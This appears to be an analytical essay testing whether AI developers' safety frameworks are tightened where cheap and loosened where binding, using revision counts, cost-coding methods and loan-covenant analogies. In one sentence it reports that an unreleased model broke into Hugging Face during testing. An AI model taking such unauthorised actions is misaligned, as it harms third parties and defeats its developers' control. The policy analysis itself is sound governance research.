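# Are AI Developers' Safety Commitments Tightened Where It Is Cheap and Loosened Where They Bind?

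## The hypothesis and the documents it concerns

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first framework in September of that year and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own frameworks. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025).

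Developers revise these documents often; Anthropic issued nine versions in less than three years. Critics often complain that companies use the revisions to add safeguards that are easy to adopt, and to relax promises just when keeping them would force a company to delay a model, upgrade its security or withhold a release. The complaint mostly concerns five developers: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and Elon Musk's company xAI (Grok).

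### How a framework works

In most frameworks, the developer names a risk domain, such as biological weapons, and describes a capability threshold within it, which is a level of dangerous ability that requires particular safeguards. The developer then tests its models to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model reaches it and the safeguards are not ready, the developer has to delay or withhold the model.

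For example, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help has to go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. For a High model, OpenAI promises suitable security during development and, before deployment, safeguards that OpenAI judges to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

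The tests, which developers call evaluations, range from question sets to experiments with people. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and ran a public biology benchmark. These tests can understate a model's abilities if testers do not try hard enough to draw them out. METR found promises to make that effort in seven of the twelve policies.

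Safeguards come in two main kinds. Deployment safeguards keep users from misusing a model. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of these: controls on who gets access, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's restrictions). Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

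The last step is the rule to delay or withhold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it is a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. This step is less common than the others. All twelve policies in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. It is also the step that can delay a developer's launch, so much of the dispute about revisions is about this rule.

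Whether the rule constrains a developer at a given moment depends on how close its models are to the threshold. A threshold is live when a current or imminent model has reached it, or when the developer cannot rule out that it has. The second condition matters because ruling out a threshold can be hard. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

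### The names of the levels

Anthropic speaks of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In version 1.0 an ASL was a label for models as well as for protections; since version 2.0 it has meant a set of safeguards only. The ASL-3 safeguards come as a Deployment Standard, against misuse, and a Security Standard, against theft of the weights. Anthropic gave its thresholds separate names:

- CBRN-3 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy such weapons.
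- CBRN-4 is the ability to give substantial help to moderately resourced state programs.
- AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps ASLs only as labels for protections the company already has in place. For future abilities, Anthropic found lists of specific controls "overly rigid", so it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

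OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Critical covers abilities that open a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. For Critical models, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time, on the ground that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

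Google DeepMind uses the term critical capability level (CCL) for a level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it. DeepMind sorts its CCLs into misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, which is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta grades risk as moderate, high or critical. For a time, xAI would deploy a system only if the system's rate of dishonesty on MASK, a test of whether models lie, was below one half.

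### The versions

| Developer | Framework (name in 2025) | Public versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (September 19, 2023); 2.0 (October 15, 2024); 2.1 (March 31, 2025); 2.2 (May 14, 2025); 3.0 (February 24, 2026); 3.1 (April 2, 2026); 3.2 (April 29, 2026); 3.3 (May 26, 2026); 3.4 (July 8, 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (December 2023); 2 (April 2025) |
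| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (May 2024); 2.0 (February 2025); 3.0 (September 2025); 3.1 (2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 1.1 (early 2025); 2 (2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Drafts (February 10 and 20, 2025); August 2025; December 30, 2025; June 30, 2026 |

The list follows the corpus that Zhu (2026) assembled up to September 2026 in *Silent Revision*. For Anthropic, it is current to December 2, 2026, when the company updated its policy page and 3.4 was still the current version. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described further voluntary steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic is taking these steps, but so far they are not part of its policy.

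OpenAI's entry is the least settled, because the company announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing.

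Version numbers also don't reflect every change. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced at the same address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. Some commitments are in companion documents, so a commitment removed from the main text may have moved to one of these, possibly in a weaker form. Anthropic has kept a separate Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework thirteen months after version 2.

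### Two claims in one complaint

Here, a commitment is one statement in a framework that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A tightening makes a commitment broader, stricter or more certain, or adds a new one. A loosening narrows, weakens or removes a commitment, or moves it to a non-binding text. The cost-asymmetry hypothesis consists of two claims.

The tightening claim is that developers tighten their safety commitments mostly where doing so makes them spend, delay or forgo little compared with what they were already doing. Codification, which means writing a practice the developer already follows into the framework, requires almost nothing new. A clear example is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, where Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts the public version of a Risk Report, its regular account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic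 noted in the changelog that its previous report already met this standard.

The loosening claim is that when developers loosen commitments, they mainly loosen ones that bind. A commitment is binding if keeping its old wording would have made the developer act differently in the months after the revision. For example, a promise to hold back any model that can design a new pathogen doesn't bind while no model is close to that ability, but starts to bind when next month's release might have it.

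Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose a developer writes its current reporting habits into its framework and, in the same revision, deletes some old rules about abilities that no model is close to having. Only the tightening claim holds here, because the new commitments require little change and the deleted rules were not constraining the developer. Another developer might take on an expensive new security program while dropping the one rule that would have held back its next model. In that case, only the loosening claim holds.

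"Concentrate" refers to rates, and raw counts can mislead. If a framework has sixty commitments, six of them binding, and a revision loosens three of the binding commitments and fifteen that were idle at the time, most of the loosenings fall on idle commitments. But the developer has loosened half of its binding commitments and only 28 percent of the idle ones (fifteen of fifty-four), so the revision supports the loosening claim. The tightening claim is harder to test this way because developers do not publish lists of the safeguards they considered and rejected.

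Neither claim is about motive. A developer may drop a binding rule to protect a launch or because the first real case showed that the rule was badly drafted, and the revised text would look much the same either way.

### Who has made the charge

The loosening half of the hypothesis is older and better known. In July 2024, when few frameworks existed, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing providers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns, so even a company that starts out safety-minded comes under pressure to maximize profit.

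They are quoted by Brittney Gallagher of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher concludes from this monitoring that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with shipping a model. This is broader than the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind, since only some of Gallagher's cases involve a revision. Anthropic revised its policy, dropping in version 3.0 its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. OpenAI, by contrast, defended a release by calling the wording of its framework ambiguous, and xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

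A developer under pressure can therefore avoid a commitment without changing its text. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described another way this could happen. Under the old rules, in Karnofsky's account, there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have meant a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, this kind of pressure complicates any test that relies on revisions alone. A company that can read a rule narrowly, or judge that its model falls just short of a threshold, has less need to rewrite the rule, so its record of revisions will make it look more committed to the rule than it was in practice.

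The tightening half of the hypothesis has received less attention. Gallagher makes a similar claim about Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to satisfy California law, saying that Anthropic designed it "to be easy to pass". But that is a judgment about one new document, and it falls far short of showing that developers' additions generally demand little of them. Zhu's count is closer to a systematic test. Zhu found that most of the traced changes to existing commitments loosened them, but coded the direction of each change, not how much it demanded of the developer.

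### Why the answer matters

Additions are the easiest part of a revision to count and publicize. By Zhu's coding, Anthropic added 26 commitments in version 3.0, the same revision in which it gave up the unilateral pause. If the hypothesis is true, a reader who judges the new text by its additions learns little about how Anthropic will act when a rule becomes hard to keep, because most of the additions have never been hard to keep.

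When a company commits to something it already does, the commitment still has some value, because employees and outsiders can notice if the practice stops. But such commitments are evidence of what the company does already. Anyone deciding whether to rely on voluntary commitments instead of regulation needs to know what the company will do when a model is finished, a threshold applies to it, and the required safeguards are three months late.

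Existing law does not settle this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets the developer change the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days. Gallagher objects that nothing in the law stops a company from weakening a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. A regulator enforcing the current text enforces only what the last revision left in place. If the loosening claim is right, the rules that revision removed will tend to be the ones that would have delayed a model that year.

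## How to code the cost of a change and whether a commitment binds

Zhu's codebook records which way each commitment changed, but not what the change cost or whether the old wording was binding. A test of the hypothesis needs all three. The coder takes two consecutive versions of a framework, matches each old commitment to its counterpart in the new text, and marks it as tightened, loosened or unchanged. The coder then gives every tightening a cost score and codes whether each commitment in the old version, including those that did not change, was binding on the day of the revision.

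### Scoring the cost

To score a new commitment, the coder first needs a baseline for what the developer was already doing. Political scientists need one too when they study treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done, which nobody can observe directly, from either the status quo when the states signed or a projection of the trend in earlier years.

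The measured cost of a developer's commitment can depend on whether the baseline is the status quo or the trend. Suppose a company has doubled its security staff every year and now promises to double it again. The promise is costly compared with the status quo, but compared with the trend it is close to codification of what the company was already doing. The trend is the better baseline where the record is long enough to show one. The baseline should also include anything the law already requires, because the developer would have to do it regardless of its framework.

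Five kinds of cost need separate scores:

| Kind of cost | Near zero when | High when | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The developer already runs the tests | Testing or monitoring uses computing power that would have trained or served models | System cards, the reports on testing that developers publish with a model |
| Delay | The new step fits the usual release schedule | A launch or training run has to wait | Release dates, announcements of a pause |
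| Lost revenue | Few customers notice the safeguard | The developer withholds a product or limits who can buy it | Access terms, product pages, financial filings |
| Engineering work | The tools are already in use | Staff have to build new filters or security systems | Compliance reports, security reports, job advertisements |
| Loss of control | Outsiders advise in private | Outsiders can publish their findings or block a decision | Evaluators' reports and their terms of access |

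Each kind of cost gets a score from 0 to 3. A 0 means the change only codifies existing practice, a 1 means it takes some staff time or paperwork, a 2 means it requires a new project or a lasting expense, and a 3 means it delays a launch, withholds a product or passes a decision to outsiders. Anthropic's promise to disclose redactions in its Risk Reports scores 0 on every kind. A rule that makes a developer stop work on a model scores 3 for delay. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI took such a step in August 2026, pausing work on Astra and slowing the model down because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities.

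The highest of the five scores is a better overall measure than their sum, which would rank a change with five trivial burdens (total 5) above a change whose only burden is a delayed launch (total 3). *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, an OECD working paper, lists "multidimensionality" among four conceptual obstacles to measuring how strict environmental rules are, and safety commitments have the same problem.

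### Deciding whether a commitment binds

The coder first establishes how close the developer's best model, released or not, was to the threshold on the date of the revision. Using the latest system card, risk report or company statement from before that date, the coder marks the threshold as distant, near or live. Constantin reported on August 7 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* referred to "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet it, and OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1. The threshold was therefore live by August 7 at the latest, more than three weeks before the designation.

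When a threshold is live, the coder also checks whether the required safeguards were already working. If they were, the developer could have kept the old rule without extra work or expense, so the commitment was not binding. The evidence comes from compliance reports, announcements that a security level is in force, and the system cards of models launched around the time of the change.

Finally, the coder looks at which models the developer released in the following six months, which large training runs it started, and which systems it began using internally. The commitment was binding if the old text, read plainly, would have stopped, delayed or attached conditions to any of these. Six months is a compromise, because a much shorter window would miss models still in training, and models improve so quickly that a much longer one would make almost any rule about dangerous abilities count as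 binding. It makes sense to repeat the analysis with windows of three and twelve months.

Some commitments, such as a promise to publish test results within a month of launch, have no threshold. For these, the coder skips the first step and asks whether a launch was due and whether the results would have been ready.

Other commitments are too vague to code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, partly because most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development. Nobody can tell whether a promise that the company "may consider" a pause would have changed a decision. The coder should mark such a commitment as undetermined, because marking it as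 idle would hide how many promises cannot be tested.

### An invented example

Suppose a coder finds 40 changes across several revisions and sorts them by whether they concern a live threshold.

| | Loosenings | Tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Near live thresholds | 12 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 8 | 16 |

Near live thresholds there are 12 loosenings and 4 tightenings, a ratio of 3. Elsewhere there are 8 loosenings and 16 tightenings, a ratio of 0.5. Dividing 3 by 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 6, which looks like strong support for the hypothesis.

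Suppose a second coder disagrees about four of the twelve loosenings near live thresholds, and argues that the models in question were still far from the threshold. Moving these four to the lower row leaves 8 loosenings and 4 tightenings near live thresholds, and 12 and 16 elsewhere. The odds ratio drops to about 2.7. Before the recoding, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 25, so the data are hard to reconcile with no difference (a ratio of 1). Afterwards it runs from about 0.65 to 11, which is consistent with no difference. Moving just two of the disputed changes is enough to bring the lower end down to about 1.

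The error is this large because all four disputed changes were loosenings. If the first coder had exaggerated proximity evenly, so that the correction moved three loosenings and one tightening, the ratio would still be 4.6. Slightly overusing the label "live" for all changes causes limited error, but overusing it only for loosenings can produce most of the effect by itself.

The table also leaves out commitments that did not change, so we can't calculate from it how often developers loosened or tightened commitments. If the old frameworks had 60 commitments near live thresholds and 40 elsewhere, then developers loosened 12 of 60 and 8 of 40, which is 20 percent of each group. The odds ratio of 6 would come entirely from how rarely developers tightened commitments near live thresholds, and the table would not support the claim that they loosened commitments more often there.

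### What research on loans adds

Economists who study bank loans have already had this argument about coding how close a party is to its limit. Many loan contracts contain covenants, clauses that require the borrower to, for example, keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. Denis and Wang (2014), in *Debt covenant renegotiations and creditor control rights*, studied renegotiations between 1996 and 2011. Most renegotiations relaxed the limits, even when the borrower had not broken any, and changes to a covenant depended partly on how far the borrower was from its limit. These findings are close to the claim that AI developers loosen safety commitments where they bind.

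The distance to a limit is easy to get wrong. Researchers often estimate it from commercial databases using one standard definition of debt or earnings, although each loan contract defines these terms differently. *Measurement Error when Estimating Covenant Violations* (2024) compares such estimates with true figures for 18,217 covenants, collected by hand from company filings. About 96% of the estimated violations had never happened. Earlier papers had used such estimates to argue that lenders overlook most violations, but the true figures did not support that finding. A coder would make a similar error by using the same public benchmark to judge how close every AI developer is to its thresholds, because each framework describes its thresholds differently. The coder should use the tests that the developer itself ties to the threshold.

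A third study finds the opposite result. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, separated short waivers, which suspend a limit for perhaps a month, from amendments that last for years. Lasting amendments more often tighten a covenant than loosen it, and 42.6 percent of them come when the borrower has violated nothing. This pattern is hard to see from the formal labels, because a waiver granted before an expected violation is legally an "amendment". Studies of safety frameworks should likewise code an exception for a single model separately from a permanent change to the rule. The comparison doesn't extend much further, because a borrower needs the lender's consent to change a covenant, while a developer can revise its framework alone.

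### Where the coding can go wrong

Nobody has a reason to loosen a rule that already leaves plenty of slack. Downs and colleagues raise this selection problem about treaties. They argue that states mostly comply because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. In their illustration, a school board member counts the mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras that rehearse less make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a developer that promised little can go for years without loosening anything, and this should not count as a clean record. A developer with no binding commitments provides no evidence about the loosening claim, so the coder should leave it out of that test. For other developers, the safest comparison is between commitments that bind and those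 that don't within the same framework.

Hindsight can also bias the coding. Anyone who knows that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026 can easily explain why the promise had become inconvenient, and will tend to judge that a commitment was binding wherever a developer loosened it. The remedy is to divide the work between two coders. One sees the old and new wording, without names or dates, and codes only the direction of the change. The other reads the old wording and the documents published before the revision, and fixes the proximity code. This second coder then sees a list of what the developer released after the revision and decides whether the commitment was binding, without learning whether or how it was changed.

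Blinding will be imperfect because the best-known revisions are hard to disguise, and a language model used as a coder may have been trained on text about them. It also matters who settles disagreements. Zhu had fresh copies of a model recode the disputed changes blind, but acknowledges that the person who then resolved the differences had written the codebook and held the hypothesis.

A developer usually knows before the public does that a model is close to a threshold, and may loosen the rule before disclosing this. Documents from before the revision will then make the threshold look distant. A second proximity code, based on documents from the six months after the revision, would catch some of these cases. If the result depends on which code the researcher uses, the timing of disclosure partly explains it.

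New commitments count as tightenings here, but some are substitutes for commitments that were removed. A company might remove a duty to pause and add a duty to publish a report, for example. Leaving out new commitments can change the result a good deal in either direction. If six of the sixteen distant tightenings in the example are new commitments, leaving them out lowers the odds ratio from 6 to 3.75. If instead two of the four tightenings near live thresholds are new, leaving those out raises it to 12. A researcher should therefore give the result both with and without new commitments, and should link each substitute to the commitment it replaced so that readers can judge the exchange as a whole.

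Developers rarely publish what a safeguard costs them, and outsiders' impressions are a poor substitute. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, measured what environmental rules cost businesses in each American state, adjusting for the state's mix of industries. The index was negatively correlated with environmental organizations' ratings of the states' efforts. So a coder shouldn't infer high cost from a developer's reputation for caution or from the tone of an announcement.

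As with industry mix, the coder has to allow for differences between developers. A rule against publishing model weights changes nothing for a company that never publishes them, so the same words can have a cost score of 0 for one developer and 3 for another. If the documents don't establish the cost, the coder can record a range, such as 1 to 3, and run the analysis with both the lowest and highest scores. If the tightening claim holds only with the lowest scores, the evidence doesn't settle it.

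A developer's public text may also differ from its practice, a limitation that Stelling and colleagues list for their own scores. If practice is stricter than the text, loosening the text may change nothing, and a new promise that looks ambitious may only describe what the company already does. If practice is laxer, a rule can look binding while staff ignore it. The coder should code what the text required separately from what the developer did, and check the second code against system cards, compliance reports and outside evaluators' findings.

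Developers' statements about how close they are to a limit need the same check. In the hand-collected loan data, borrowers' figures bunch around the limits, which suggests that some firms adjust their numbers to avoid a violation. Karnofsky describes pressure to find that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and this could produce the same bunching in test results. Where an outside evaluator has tested the model, the evaluator's findings should count for more than the developer's.

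### What would refute each claim

The hypothesis can easily become unfalsifiable. If a developer keeps a commitment at a live threshold, a critic can always reply that the commitment can't have been binding. To prevent this, researchers have to code whether each commitment binds, and state which results would count against each claim, before they look at whether the commitments were tightened or loosened.

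The loosening claim fails if developers loosen binding commitments no more often than ones that don't bind. It also fails if loosenings cluster near live thresholds but the required safeguards were mostly ready, because the old rules would then have been easy to keep. Because the claim is about rates, neither a single difficult act of restraint nor one famous broken promise is enough to settle it.

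A weak result from a small sample doesn't refute the claim either. If the true odds ratio is 1, a researcher needs about 130 commitments to get a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a ratio of 2, even if the commitments are split equally among the four combinations of binding or idle and loosened or not. Few commitments bind at any one time, so the real split is uneven and the sample must be larger. Changes made in the same revision also tend to share a cause, so they provide less information than the same number of independent changes. A single revision therefore can't refute the claim, and a serious test has to pool data from several developers.

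Researchers have no lists of the safeguards developers rejected, but they can use other developers' frameworks as a partial substitute when testing the tightening claim. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the leading practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. For each developer, a researcher can therefore list commitments that at least one competitor has judged feasible, score what each would cost that developer, and compare the ones it adopted in its next revision with the ones it passed over. If the adopted commitments cost as much as the others, the tightening claim is wrong.

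This comparison is biased in the developers' favor because the list leaves out safeguards that no company has adopted, which are probably the most expensive ones. If developers still picked mainly the cheap items, the case for the tightening claim is stronger than it appears from the numbers.

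## What a count of changed commitments shows

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers for *Silent Revision*. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu traced their commitments through twelve revisions. Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments loosened them. This figure depends on choices about what to count, and the revisions with the most loosening are poor tests of the hypothesis.

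### How Zhu counted

Zhu compared each old commitment with its counterpart in the next version and gave it one of five outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Weakened, removed and relocated commitments count as loosenings here. Commitments that appear only in the newer text are additions. The resulting sheet has 710 rows, and a commitment that lasted through several xAI versions appears several times.

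The count includes only material changes. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what the developer must do after a given test result. Going from "we will" to "we may" is material, while rewording a promise at the same strength is not. If a developer lists three kinds of test, dropping one is material when the list was introduced with "including", but not when it was introduced with "for example", because then the promise didn't depend on the items listed.

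Some changes tighten a commitment in one respect and loosen it in another, as when a developer promises to test more often but on fewer models. Zhu codes all 54 of these as weakened, which raises the loosening share. Without them the share is 70 percent, and if they all counted as tightenings it would be about 58 percent.

The count omits Google DeepMind's first revision and six of Anthropic's smaller ones. Zhu mainly wanted to know whether developers disclose their changes, and saw no need to trace the five Anthropic revisions for which the company had published marked-up comparisons showing every edit. As a check, Zhu did trace the change from version 3.0 to 3.1 separately and found 56 of 61 commitments unchanged, four weakened and one new. The omissions matter more for the cost-asymmetry hypothesis than they did for Zhu's study, because they include version 2.2, which Anthropic issued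 in May 2025, days before it launched Claude Opus 4.

### Three quarters, or just under half

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent) loosened the commitment. The 95 percent confidence interval is 70 to 80 percent, and leaving out any one developer gives a share between 67 and 78 percent.

Developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a tightening, the loosening share falls to 48 percent. (Zhu's tables differ by one change, so the total is 479 or 480, but the percentage is the same.) If the 54 mixed changes also count as tightenings, the share falls to 37 percent.

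The 75 percent figure is more relevant to the loosening claim, because that claim is about what developers do with promises they have already made. Assessing the tightening claim requires including the additions, which outnumber the tightenings of existing commitments by more than two to one. But Zhu's count gives every addition the same weight, whether it requires the developer to write a sentence or to build a new security program. The count also depends on how much a company writes. Meta's version 2 accounts for 57 of the additions, a third of the total, and without Meta the share with additions included is 55 percent.

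Neither percentage takes in the commitments that developers left alone. With those included, the sheet has about 537 old commitments, of which developers loosened 43 percent, tightened 14 percent and left 43 percent materially unchanged. The revisions differ a good deal:

| Revision | Old commitments | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Loosened, as share of changed | Loosened, as share of all old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
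| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 73% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% | 81% |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% | 64% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 6 or 7 | 8 | 74% | 52% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73% | 65% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 50% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% | 23% |
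| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63% | 40% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% | 15% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 2% |

The table omits xAI's revision of February 20, 2025, which changed one commitment. Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, have little effect on the total, which is 76 percent for the other five developers alone.

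Anthropic loosened so many commitments in version 3.0, 56 of 69, that the count can hardly show whether loosening was concentrated in the binding ones, even though the revision looks like the best evidence for the loosening claim because the company was by then struggling to rule out its threshold for automated AI research. If six of the 69 commitments were binding and Anthropic loosened all six, it would still have loosened 50 of the other 63, or 79 percent. If it had picked its 56 loosenings at random, all six binding commitments would have been among them about 27 percent of the time. A revision with few loosenings is a better test. Google DeepMind loosened only six of 39 commitments in version 3.1, so if those six were binding and most of the other 33 weren't, that revision alone would be strong evidence for the loosening claim.

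### How developers describe their own revisions

Zhu also checked each material change against the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. A change counts as announced if a reader of the account would learn that the commitment, or a specific group containing it, had changed in that direction. It counts as partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its group but not the direction of the change. Otherwise it counts as silent. xAI published no accounts, so the comparison covers eight revisions by the other six developers.

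On the strict reading, which counts a partial announcement as a miss, the accounts miss 70 percent of loosenings (130 of 187) and 52 percent of tightenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, which counts only complete silence, they miss 33 and 30 percent, so most of the difference comes from vague mentions. For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In its changelog, it reported "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" but did not say that the schedule had become slower.

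Even the strict gap is less certain than Zhu's p-value of 0.022 suggests, because the test treats all 241 changes as independent although they come from only eight revisions. In seven of the eight, the accounts miss a larger share of loosenings than of tightenings. If direction made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. One of the seven is Anthropic's version 3.0, where the shares are 77 percent and 75 percent, the latter based on only four tightenings.

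The lenient figures depend heavily on the coder's judgment. After Zhu reviewed the disputed rows, the lenient rate for all changes, including additions, fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent.

The cost-asymmetry hypothesis makes no prediction about disclosure, but these results affect how outsiders judge it, because someone who follows revisions through the companies' announcements will tend to undercount loosenings. There is little sign, though, that developers disclose least about the changes that would matter most to the hypothesis. On the strict reading, the companies' accounts omit 53 percent of the changes to what a test result obliges the developer to do, compared with 78 percent of the changes to internal governance. Anthropic, for example, explained at length why it was giving up the unilateral pause.

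### The comparison that remains undone

Zhu did not code for cost or proximity to a threshold, so a promise to stop training and a promise to name the committees that review a model each count as one row.

Zhu sorted the commitments into nine categories, which allow a rough substitute. Rules about thresholds, the consequences of test results, security and mitigation can hold up a launch, which rules about governance and disclosure usually can't. If developers loosen commitments where they bind, loosenings should make up a larger share of the changes in the first four categories than in governance and disclosure. The paper reports 232 material changes in the first four and 133 in the other two, but it doesn't break them down into loosenings, tightenings and additions. Zhu's released coding sheet has the category and direction for every row, but the test has not been done.

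If additions make up the same proportion of every category, the comparison would cover roughly 148 changes in the first group and 85 in the second. The loosening shares would then have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and by more after allowing for changes made in the same revision. The categories are also only a proxy for how much a commitment constrains a developer. A governance rule that lets an outsider block a release can constrain a developer far more than a threshold no model is near.

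### How far to trust the coding

Zhu was the only human coder, and a Claude model assisted with the first pass. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Three further runs of the same model agreed with one another about the outcomes, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

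Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows. Their loosening shares were 78 and 77 percent, compared with 85 percent in Zhu's final codes for the same rows. So the true share could easily be several points below 75 percent, but tightenings seem unlikely to be the majority under these rules.

Agreement among Claude models can't expose a mistake they all make, and Anthropic, which trains them, is one of the companies under study. The results show no sign that the models favored Anthropic. Its two traced revisions have the second and third highest loosening shares in the table, and removing Anthropic lowers the overall share to 67 percent, more than removing any other developer does.

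### Two expert assessments

Stelling and colleagues reached a similar view with a different method. While they were scoring the twelve frameworks, xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions. They list two changes at xAI and five at Google DeepMind that lowered the companies' scores, mostly by replacing firm promises with discretionary wording or specific detail with general wording. They conclude that some commitments weakened "without clear justification". They concede that some changes may reflect learning or affect only the public text, which outsiders can't easily tell without a changelog that gives reasons. They think this may matter most when a change is made close to a major deployment decision.

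Their lists contain only losses, whereas Zhu counted 34 loosenings, 16 or 17 tightenings and 15 additions in the same two revisions. Zhu used some examples from these lists to calibrate the coding, so Zhu's results are not an independent confirmation.

The second assessment covers the rule most likely to delay a launch. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" when their models approach danger lines, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

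This finding bears more directly on the loosening claim than Zhu's total does, because a pause is close to the most burdensome requirement a framework can contain. But it doesn't establish that any of the four pledges was binding when the company changed it. The cut-off date is also two months before OpenAI stopped work on Astra.

The panel has some known leanings. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. The institute also took its criteria for safety frameworks, and part of its evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, although the panel gave its own grades.

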